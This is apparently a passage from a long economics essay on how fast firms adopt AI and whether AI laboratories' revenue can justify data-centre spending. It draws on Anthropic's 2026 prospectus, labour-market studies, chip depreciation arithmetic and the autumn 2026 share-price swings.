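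Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in that debate, also expected slow adoption and said it had been about as slow as he predicted. He expects bottlenecks to remain even after AI surpasses people at every important mental task, but thinks the economy would then get past them in about a year rather than twenty. He points to how quickly American car factories switched to building planes in the Second World War.

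Dario Amodei takes a position between them. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". His example is Claude Code, which a developer at a large company can set up as easily as one at a start-up. The large company still adopts it months later than the start-up, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan how to give it to, say, 3,000 developers. Both use the same product, so the delay can't come from the model.

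Amodei also said he doesn't believe today's models are basically AGI. He thinks that even after AI matches a "country of geniuses", revenue might take one or two years, or at a stretch five, to reach trillions of dollars.

These arguments imply different patterns:

| | Where use should grow first | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Where a newcomer can read everything the job requires, as in a code base | Slowly until models learn on the job, then very fast |
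| Narayanan and Kapoor | Where mistakes are cheap and few rules apply | Over decades, even if models improve quickly |
| Amodei | Among individual developers and start-ups, then in large firms | Severalfold a year |

All three would expect programming to come early, so its lead doesn't help to decide between them.

### Comparing revenue with wages

Patel's main evidence is the gap between AI laboratories' revenue and knowledge workers' pay. In December 2025 he put the pay of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year, and said that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude (ten thousand times) lower. If the pay is between $10 trillion and $50 trillion, that puts the revenue at $1 billion to $5 billion.

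The labs were already earning much more. OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) above $20 billion for 2025, and Amodei put Anthropic's at $9 billion to $10 billion, for a total of about $29 billion. By September 2026 the total was about $135 billion, though this figure relies on unnamed sources. Axios reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, and Reuters reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July.

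| Knowledge workers' yearly pay | Gap at $29 billion | Gap at $135 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 345 times (2.5 orders) | 74 times (1.9 orders) |
| $30 trillion | 1,034 times (3.0 orders) | 222 times (2.3 orders) |
| $50 trillion | 1,724 times (3.2 orders) | 370 times (2.6 orders) |

The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and has since shrunk to a little over two. The OpenAI figure may be too high, since a report in August put it at just over $40 billion. With that figure, the gap would still be about 2.5 orders of magnitude at $30 trillion. The table also leaves out Google and every other AI developer.

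A more basic problem is that revenue depends on price as well as ability:

AI revenue = workers' pay × share of their work that AI does × AI's price as a fraction of theirs

With pay of $30 trillion and revenue of $135 billion, AI revenue equals 0.45 percent of pay. If AI charges half of what people would, it does about 0.9 percent of the work. If competition pushes its price down to a tenth of what people would charge, it does 4.5 percent. Even an AI that could do everything might earn far less than the people it replaced. The formula also treats all revenue as payment for work that people would otherwise have done, which wasn't true when Bateman asked ChatGPT about his taxes.

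The growth in revenue is more informative than the gap. Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year, and Amodei guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. If the Reuters figure is right, the run rate grew from about $10 billion to $65 billion in seven months, or roughly 25-fold a year. Firms' purchasing rules and the law can't have changed much in that time, while the models improved a lot. This suggests that many customers had been waiting for better models, as Patel would expect. Narayanan could fairly reply that buying AI is an early stage, and that reorganising a business around it takes much longer.

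### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031.

Over roughly the same period, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled. Consumers and foreign customers account for some of that growth, but much of it probably came from firms that already used AI and started using far more. The Census figure can't show this because it counts a hairdresser with one employee the same as a bank, and a firm that occasionally asks a chatbot for help the same as one that runs thousands of agents.

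McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, covers the depth of adoption more fully. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Patel could argue that the agents aren't good enough to pay for themselves, and Narayanan could argue that the companies haven't yet reorganised. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask firms what happened when they gave agents particular tasks.

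### More tasks, or more of the same ones?

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to this by matching conversations with Claude to tasks in the US government's list of occupations. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in February. Some came from Claude.ai, the chat service, and others from the API, through which companies and programmers connect Claude to their own software.

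On Claude.ai, use seemed to spread out. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations, down from 24 percent in November. On the API, the share of the top ten tasks rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to 33 percent in February.

But most of the increase in the variety of uses on Claude.ai had little to do with work. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, so work stayed at about 46 percent. People asked more about sports results and home maintenance, and some programmers moved to Claude Code, which is counted as API use. Almost every task in the sample had appeared in an earlier sample. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed close to 49 percent.

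On the API, the shares of two kinds of automated work outside coding at least doubled in three months: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring financial markets. Overall, though, the February data look more like deeper use of familiar tasks than a spread to new ones. The measure is crude because it counts a task as seen even if very few people have tried it. A task's share can also fall while its use grows. If total use quadruples while the share halves, people are doing that task with Claude twice as often.

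The latest edition, from June, has no new figure for the top ten tasks but gives better evidence of depth. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

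The difference persisted when both groups used the same model, which suggests that the product affects how much work people delegate. It may also mean that people who like to delegate choose Claude Code.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, who tended to say that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic sees Claude doing in their occupations. This may reflect unused ability, but keen users may also overrate AI, and 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers involved judgment and knowing the situation, which seems close to Patel's objection.

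### The same model in different firms

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This supports Narayanan and Amodei, because if ability were the only limit, reorganising a firm wouldn't make AI much more useful.

The economists studied about 300 uses of AI. Inc. Russia reports that 55 percent increased the amount or quality of work, while 19 percent had brought no clear benefit so far. In 6 percent, another stage of the work limited the gain, and in 5 percent, checking cancelled out the time saved. The effect of the remaining 8 percent was uncertain. The interviewees mentioned these obstacles:

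| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Amount of AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Expert checks and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical clients | 13 |
| Regulators | 4 |

Two of the top three obstacles in the counts are about checking AI output, which firms do largely because it is sometimes wrong. A more reliable model would need less checking, so Inc. Russia is too quick to conclude from the counts that the main obstacles lie outside the AI's abilities.

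Staff resistance is a clearer example of how firms themselves can slow adoption. One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90 percent of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. Its managers thought employees would need only two minutes to check each application after automation, but employees who feared for their jobs kept spending more than ten. The managers may have underestimated the time needed. At another company, resistance led managers to drop an AI agent that was already in use.

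Regulators came up only four times in Anthropic's interviews, but this is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor because Anthropic interviewed only its own customers. That sample would exclude a hospital whose lawyers had forbidden it to use Claude, or a firm that had tried Claude and given up. The results also come mainly from what people said, with little financial data to confirm them.

Anthropic is a useful extreme case, since few firms can be more willing to reorganise around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. People's attention had become the bottleneck. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would have taken employees half their working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds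 that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person.

The gains were also much larger in code than elsewhere. From December 2025 to May 2026, code commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Contracts per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and invoices per accounts employee 1.4-fold. Some of this would probably have happened without AI, because salespeople close more deals when demand for the product is growing very fast. If even Anthropic's accounts staff process only 1.4 times as many invoices, reluctant managers can't be the whole reason other firms gain so little. The agents may lack ability, or the staff may have other work that AI doesn't speed up.

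### Young workers' jobs

A firm can respond to AI by hiring fewer people long before it lays anyone off. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed said AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. About two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, nine had cut contracted work, and ten had hired more because of AI.

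Junior staff seem most affected. At Anthropic, their share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Total technical hiring grew, but unless it tripled, the company hired fewer juniors than before.

The best-known evidence for the wider economy comes from payroll records studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. Tawil cites their November 2025 estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

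Payroll records cover enough people for researchers to compare young and older workers, or jobs more and less exposed to AI, within the same firm. This rules out some other explanations, such as a bad year in which a firm cuts every group of staff at the same rate. But the comparison only measures how one group changed relative to the other. If employment fell from 100 to 90 in the exposed group and grew from 100 to 111 in the comparison group, the gap would be 19 percent, although the exposed group lost only 10 percent of its jobs. The young people who missed out on these jobs may also have found other work.

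The Stanford result can be consistent with Wu's finding that graduate unemployment hasn't risen, because unemployment counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't unemployed, and neither is one who goes back to university. Wu's result is good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but it can't show whether firms are closing the usual routes into particular careers.

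Figures on layoffs have a similar limitation. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment benefits were below 200,000 for a second week in a row in September 2026. That figure doesn't include people who never got a first job. Job advertisements on Indeed would reflect weaker hiring, and after almost four years of decline they were no longer lower than a year earlier. But total advertisements can recover even if those for junior programmers don't.

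If AI did cause the gap, that is evidence against the idea that firms will take decades to respond. It also fits Patel's view that models can't learn on the job. A new graduate knows little about the workplace, so models are a closer substitute for her than for a colleague with ten years' experience.

Remote work may explain some of the gap instead. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so people can do them from home. Training a beginner is harder when her colleagues aren't in the room, so firms that let staff work remotely may have hired experienced people. Comparing workers within one firm doesn't rule this out, because the firm's programmers may work from home while its warehouse staff can't.

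The timing somewhat favours AI as the explanation, since remote work took off in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But firms may have needed a few years to notice that beginners were learning less at home, and rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring also hit technology jobs around 2022. A better test would be to track hiring in exposed jobs at firms that have brought everyone back to the office. If remote work is to blame, those firms should start hiring beginners again.

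## Whether AI revenue can justify the investment

A firm that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may still gain a great deal from it. The companies that built the data centres can't wait that long, because they will have worn out about two sets of chips by then. Jared Bernstein told Krugman on 12 November 2026 that the industry's capital expenditure, mainly on data centres and chips, had passed $1 trillion since 2024, with about $6 trillion planned through 2030. He put the industry's revenue at a little under $300 billion and estimated that it would have to be $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending.

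### Bernstein's sum

Bernstein assumed that chips wear out after five or six years and that investors want a return of about 10 percent a year, or 3 to 4 percent by a more lenient standard. The rest follows from the formula banks use to set mortgage payments:

yearly gross profit needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the amount spent, r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before paying for the equipment itself. Equipment that costs $1 trillion and lasts five years has to earn about $264 billion a year to return 10 percent. Other assumptions give these amounts for each $1 trillion:

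| Equipment lasts | 4% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $360 billion | $402 billion |
| 5 years | $225 billion | $264 billion |
| 6 years | $191 billion | $230 billion |
| 10 years | $123 billion | $163 billion |

Chip life matters more than the rate of return. If chips last three years instead of six, their owners need $172 billion more a year at a 10 percent return. Raising the return from 4 to 10 percent adds only about $40 billion a year.

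Dividing gross profit by the margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, gives the revenue needed. For $6 trillion of equipment that lasts five years:

| Margin | 4% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 60% | $2.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 75% | $1.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

Bernstein didn't mention a margin, but his $2 trillion to $3 trillion fits these figures well. He also seems to assume that all $6 trillion of equipment is in use at once, but most of it doesn't exist yet.

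Suppose companies spent $0.2 trillion in 2024, $0.4 trillion in 2025 and $0.8 trillion in 2026, and then spend $0.2 trillion more each year than the year before. Spending from 2026 to 2030 then adds up to $6 trillion. If each year's equipment starts work the following January and lasts five years, a 10 percent return and a 60 percent margin require this much revenue:

| Year | Equipment in use | Revenue needed |
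|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $0.62 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | $1.06 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | $1.58 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.8 trillion | $2.11 trillion |
| 2031 | $6.0 trillion | $2.64 trillion |

At this illustrative level of yearly spending, present revenue roughly covers the equipment already in use, but it has to grow by about 55 percent a year for five years to cover what the industry plans to build. Companies can cancel some of those plans if demand falls short.

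Revenue of $300 billion may be too high a starting point. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, adding up the two companies' revenue counts some of the customer's money twice. In a January debate with colleagues, Michael Burry put final users' spending on AI products at under $100 billion, compared with $400 billion of Nvidia chip sales. If final users now spend $200 billion, revenue has to grow by about 68 percent a year.

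But the money also pays for buildings and power supplies. If these make up 40 percent of the spending and last 20 years, the gross profit needed on each $1 trillion falls from $264 billion to $205 billion. Burry doubts that the buildings will stay useful for that long, because he expects that today's data centres won't be able to handle the chips made a few years from now.

### Chip life and debt

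A chip can keep working long after it stops earning much. If a new chip does the same work with a third of the electricity, the owner of an old one has to charge less rent for it. Burry argues that either Nvidia's chips last five or six years and companies need fewer of them, or they last two or three years and the earnings of the big cloud companies collapse.

Accounting can hide the difference for a while. A company that buys $120 billion of chips deducts $20 billion a year from its profits if it spreads the cost over six years, and $40 billion a year if it spreads the cost over three. Companies deduct nothing for equipment until they put it into service, and Burry suspects that some will use this rule to hide equipment that will never pay for itself. He also points to Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, who said he had slowed some construction to avoid getting stuck with four or five years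 of depreciation on one generation of chips.

So far, though, there isn't much sign of idle chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes a filing with the US stock market regulator in which Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it can get. Between July and September, the company bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts, which cost it much more than long ones. During such a shortage, even owners of old chips should be able to rent them out. But shortages are normal in a boom, and they don't show what a chip bought in 2026 will earn in 2030.

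Misjudging how long chips last is more dangerous when the money is borrowed. The big technology companies paid for the early spending from their profits, and Bernstein says he and his co-author Ryan Cummings began worrying about debt only later. Burry argues that private lenders now finance the boom as much as public markets do, and that many loans are written as if the assets would last two decades, although the cloud companies renting them can leave after four or five years. On a 20-year loan of $100 at 8 percent with equal yearly payments, the borrower still owes $87 after five years, and if the tenant leaves then, the lender's collateral is a building and its old chips.

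### Anthropic's accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders had to judge whether an AI laboratory could make money mostly from leaks and company statements. Anthropic then published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The table uses figures from two Financial Express articles, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

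| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | −$0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not the months since, so the 2026 figures are a little less reliable. They still support press reports of a run rate above $65 billion, since four quarters at the latest quarter's revenue would total $68 billion.

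Most headlines reported a much larger number, a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors by selling notes that convert into its shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months.

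Whether an AI company is profitable depends on what counts as a cost. Anthropic reports an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.5 billion for July to September, or 15 percent of revenue. That figure excludes about $2 billion set aside to match employees' donations, as well as the pay staff receive in shares. Burry is right to insist that pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders. Counting it as a cost, but still excluding the donations, reduces the profit to about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Bernstein says AI companies' operating losses are far larger than those of Amazon, Google or Uber in their early years, but that is no longer true of Anthropic in 2026.

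However, its margins got worse. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on computing in the third quarter, up from 48 percent in the second. Most of that money goes to companies such as Amazon and Google, which have to pay for electricity and staff before they recover the price of the chips. So Anthropic could make a good profit while its suppliers lose money on their data centres, or the reverse.

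Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments whose amounts aren't fixed. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, whereas a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs to 2036. Anthropic has to pay for any contract it can't cancel, whether or not it uses the computing power.

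The $447.5 billion works out to about $105 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on computing, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year until 2030, or 2.7 times its current revenue. That seems achievable for a company whose revenue grew 47 percent in its last quarter. But it would need more revenue if it bought more computing power, which Mowshowitz expects it to do.

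### Who keeps the gains

If Furman is right that users can switch easily and that older models are good enough, AI could be extremely useful and still earn little for the companies that build it. As an example of easy switching, he told Krugman that if a user complains to Claude about the bills, Claude will say that ChatGPT might be cheaper and give the user a file to take there.

The prospectus gives Furman some support. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers have no long-term contract. Growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to several unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI, and Anthropic's shortage of computing power may also have contributed. But Financial Express reports evidence against Furman's view, since existing customers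 were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They could be loyal to Anthropic, or they could be buying far more AI from every provider.

Burry also worries about the firms that buy AI. He tells a story about a department store Warren Buffett owned in the 1960s, which had to install an escalator because the store across the street had put one in. Both stores paid for an expensive machine and neither gained an advantage, so only the shoppers were better off. Similarly, if every law firm uses AI to write contracts in half the time, clients will expect to pay less for contracts. The firms would still have to buy the AI, so its makers would still have revenue, but they lose out when several of them sell similar products.

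Burry also thinks AI may shrink the market it enters. If it replaces a $500 software licence with a $50 one, the customer saves $450 and the software industry loses $450 in revenue. Patel asked whether this was the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. People might want ten times as much software at a tenth of the price, which would keep total spending the same. Burry replied that new markets do appear, but more slowly than excited people expect.

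The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in America kept only about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to everyone else, mostly to customers through lower prices. If AI brought benefits worth $10 trillion a year, a 2.2 percent share would give its developers $220 billion a year.

However, Nordhaus was measuring profit above the ordinary return on capital, so his estimate doesn't imply that data centres will fail to earn 10 percent. Railways and electricity companies have often earned an ordinary return while their customers got most of the benefit. The estimate is more worrying for shareholders who have paid a price that only extraordinary profits would justify. The estimate is also an average over many innovations, and a company with a patent or a monopoly can keep much more of the benefit.

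### The case for the spending

The best argument for the investment is how fast revenue has grown. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research firm, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Reaching that from $68 billion would require growth of 50 to 60 percent a year, only a little more than Anthropic grew in its slow third quarter alone.

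But a few quarters of growth are little help in predicting revenue in 2030. If Anthropic kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would reach a run rate of $345 billion in just over a year. If its growth rate instead kept falling by two thirds each quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, its run rate would level off at about $84 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes how the slowdown looked on the day the new figures came out. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

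In January, Burry said he would reconsider if revenue from AI applications reached $500 billion or more. Bernstein's figure of just under $300 billion is still well short of that. Patel said the same month that he would be surprised if the AI laboratories earned less than $40 billion or more than $200 billion in 2026. The laboratories have almost certainly passed the lower figure, since Anthropic alone had booked $33 billion by the end of September.

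Patel's second argument is that the market for AI is labour. Burry says the software industry takes in less than $1 trillion a year, so $2 trillion to $3 trillion sounds absurd if AI is a kind of software, but it is perhaps a tenth of what the world pays its knowledge workers. The argument holds only if AI comes to do their work and can be sold at a decent price. Patel openly accepts the first condition. He thinks forecasts of what AI will be able to do are more informative than revenue so far, and that if a chip could run a mind as productive as the best human ones, the world would be investing far too little.

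Burry and Patel also disagree about how to judge a company that spends this much. Burry looks at the return on invested capital (yearly profit divided by the money invested), and he expects it to fall at the big technology companies until 2035. Patel would rather own a large business with a low return than a small one with a high return. But growth benefits shareholders only when the extra investment earns more than it costs. Suppose a company earns $4 billion a year on $10 billion of capital, then invests another $100 billion that earns $5 billion a year. Its profit more than doubles to $9 billion, but if the new capital costs 8 percent a year, or $8 billion, the expansion loses shareholders $3 billion a year.

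By Furman's reasoning, $1.5 trillion is a fair price for Anthropic if the company has about a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $500 billion. Because people can reasonably disagree about whether that chance is 1 percent or 20 percent, Furman isn't confident enough to call the price wrong.

This reasoning doesn't apply to lenders. A shareholder gets a share of the $10 trillion, but a bank that has financed a data centre gets at most its money back with interest, so a small chance of enormous profits can't make up for a large chance of default. As debt pays for more of the boom, more of its funders need AI to do reasonably well in the ordinary case.

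### The autumn of 2026

In October, investors began selling AI and technology shares around the world. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes the selling to rising borrowing costs and doubts that the spending would pay off quickly enough. According to Krugman, shares in the largest cloud companies fell 27 percent from their peak, and the price of insuring AI companies' bonds against default rose sharply. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) reports that the Australian data centre company Firmus pulled back from its planned share sale.

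Companies still kept raising money. Meta set out to sell up to $95 billion of new shares, and SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company showed them some of its finances.

Anthropic sold shares on 18 November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that reports of the company's value differ because some include shares that employees and others were still due to receive. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion without those shares and about $1.5 trillion with them. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, which later rose to $93.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic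 shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately. All six make or sell chips or computing power, so some of that money will probably come back to them as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the same amount from a pension fund would be.

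The price then moved wildly:

| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Price in the sale | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
| 3 December | Highest price | $122.18 |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Between 25 November and 3 December they rose 65 percent from their lowest point to their highest, based on the low and the record high reported in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Claude can't have become 65 percent more useful in eight days, so the low price was not reliable evidence that a bubble was bursting, and the record high is no more reliable. Professional estimates also differed widely,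 from $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

### Booms, crashes and working technologies

Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* describes a pattern that the economist Charles Kindleberger found in centuries of financial crises. Investors have good reason to be excited about a new technology, but they get too excited and borrow to invest more. When prices fall, the debts remain. American railways followed this pattern until the panic of 1873. Railway building then collapsed for several years, but the country still had far more track in 1880 than in 1870.

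In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost almost 80 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people online kept growing. The recession was fairly mild, partly because companies and investors had borrowed less than in other booms.

Railway and internet shares crashed even though both technologies worked, but the boom in expert systems ended because many of the programs disappointed their users. A crash is therefore only weak evidence that a technology has fallen short. Suppose AI shares have an 80 percent chance of crashing if the models are near their limits and a 50 percent chance if they aren't, because investors may overbuild either way. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before a crash should afterwards put the chance that the models are near their limits at about 62 percent.

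The reason for a crash would be better evidence about AI's abilities than the crash itself. If customers cancelled their subscriptions because agents made too many mistakes, that would be strong evidence against the technology. If AI use kept growing while competition drove prices down, shareholders would lose just as much, but their losses would not be evidence that AI lacks ability.

Share prices can fall even if nobody has made a mistake. In 2009 the economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published a model of technological revolutions in which investors are rational throughout. At first, nobody knows how productive the new technology is, and only a small part of the economy depends on it. This uncertainty tends to raise the price of its shares, because investors can gain far more from a huge success than they can lose from a failure. As good news arrives, the price rises further.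 But if the technology does well enough for the whole economy to adopt it, its risks affect the whole economy too. Investors can no longer avoid those risks by also owning other assets, so they demand a higher return, and prices fall.

A simple formula for the value of a growing stream of profits shows how this can happen:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors expect a profit of $10 that grows 3 percent a year, and require a return of 7 percent, the price is $250. If good news raises the expected profit to $12 but the required return rises to 10 percent, the price drops to $171, a fall of almost a third, although the business is doing better.

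AI may have become a risk that investors can't easily diversify away. Planet Money cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which 42 AI-related companies account for about two thirds of the rise in America's main share index since early 2024, so even someone who owns a broad fund can hardly avoid the risk. Investors can't judge from prices alone whether a rise and fall is rational, because an irrational bubble would produce the same pattern. Krugman looked for other signs of mania and found fewer than he expected. He recalls that bars showed financial news instead of sports in the late 1990s, and he sees no such popular obsession with AI shares.

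The railway and telecoms booms left behind assets that lasted. A bankrupt railway's tracks could carry trains for decades, and telecoms companies that went bust in 2001 left optical fibre that other firms later bought cheaply. Most AI investment goes into chips that may be worth little in five years. If customers arrive late, the companies that bought those chips will have to buy replacements.

### How a crash would affect AI

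Data centres would keep running after a crash. On the illustrative spending path above, if companies stopped buying equipment at the end of 2026, they would still have $1.4 trillion of it in use every year from 2027 to 2029, then $1.2 trillion in 2030, and none in 2032. The lack of growth in the first few years would still matter a lot for research, because Aschenbrenner counted on the computing power behind leading models roughly tripling every year. Laboratories would have to rely on better algorithms and training data, and would probably postpone their largest training runs.

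The effect on individual companies would vary. Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments before its share sale, nearly twice what it has to pay for computing and other commitments over the following year. But it warns in its filing that its suppliers may be unable to borrow enough to buy the chips it has ordered, so a laboratory can run short of computing power even when it has plenty of money.

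A crash might make existing models cheaper to run. Suppose a data centre rents out a chip for $3 an hour, of which 60 cents pays for electricity and upkeep and the rest repays a loan. If the owner goes bankrupt and someone buys the chip for very little, the new owner can make money at $1 an hour. More tasks would then be worth handing over to AI. But investors would also stop subsidising the AI laboratories, which could push prices up. Whether prices rose or fell overall would depend on how much spare capacity there was, and any savings from cheap chips would last only until those chips needed replacing.

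A recession could also speed up automation. Krugman thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause one, probably worse than the slump that followed the dot-com boom, with unemployment staying high for years. Planet Money describes research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu on jobs threatened by earlier waves of automation. Between 1990 and 2017, 88 percent of the fall in those jobs' share of American employment took place during recessions or within months of them. A growing firm may put off reorganising its accounts department for years, but one that has just lost a fifth of its sales has to cut costs, and may buy software instead of rehiring when business recovers.

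There were only three recessions in those years, and the timing doesn't prove that they caused the automation. The machines and programs that replaced those workers were already well tested, while AI agents still need a lot of checking. A firm in trouble may lack the money to reorganise and the staff to check an agent's work, and an AI subscription is one of the easier costs to cut. Any early effect would probably be on hiring. Most of the firms that Anthropic interviewed were already using AI to hire fewer people, and in a recession they could do that without saying that AI was the reason.
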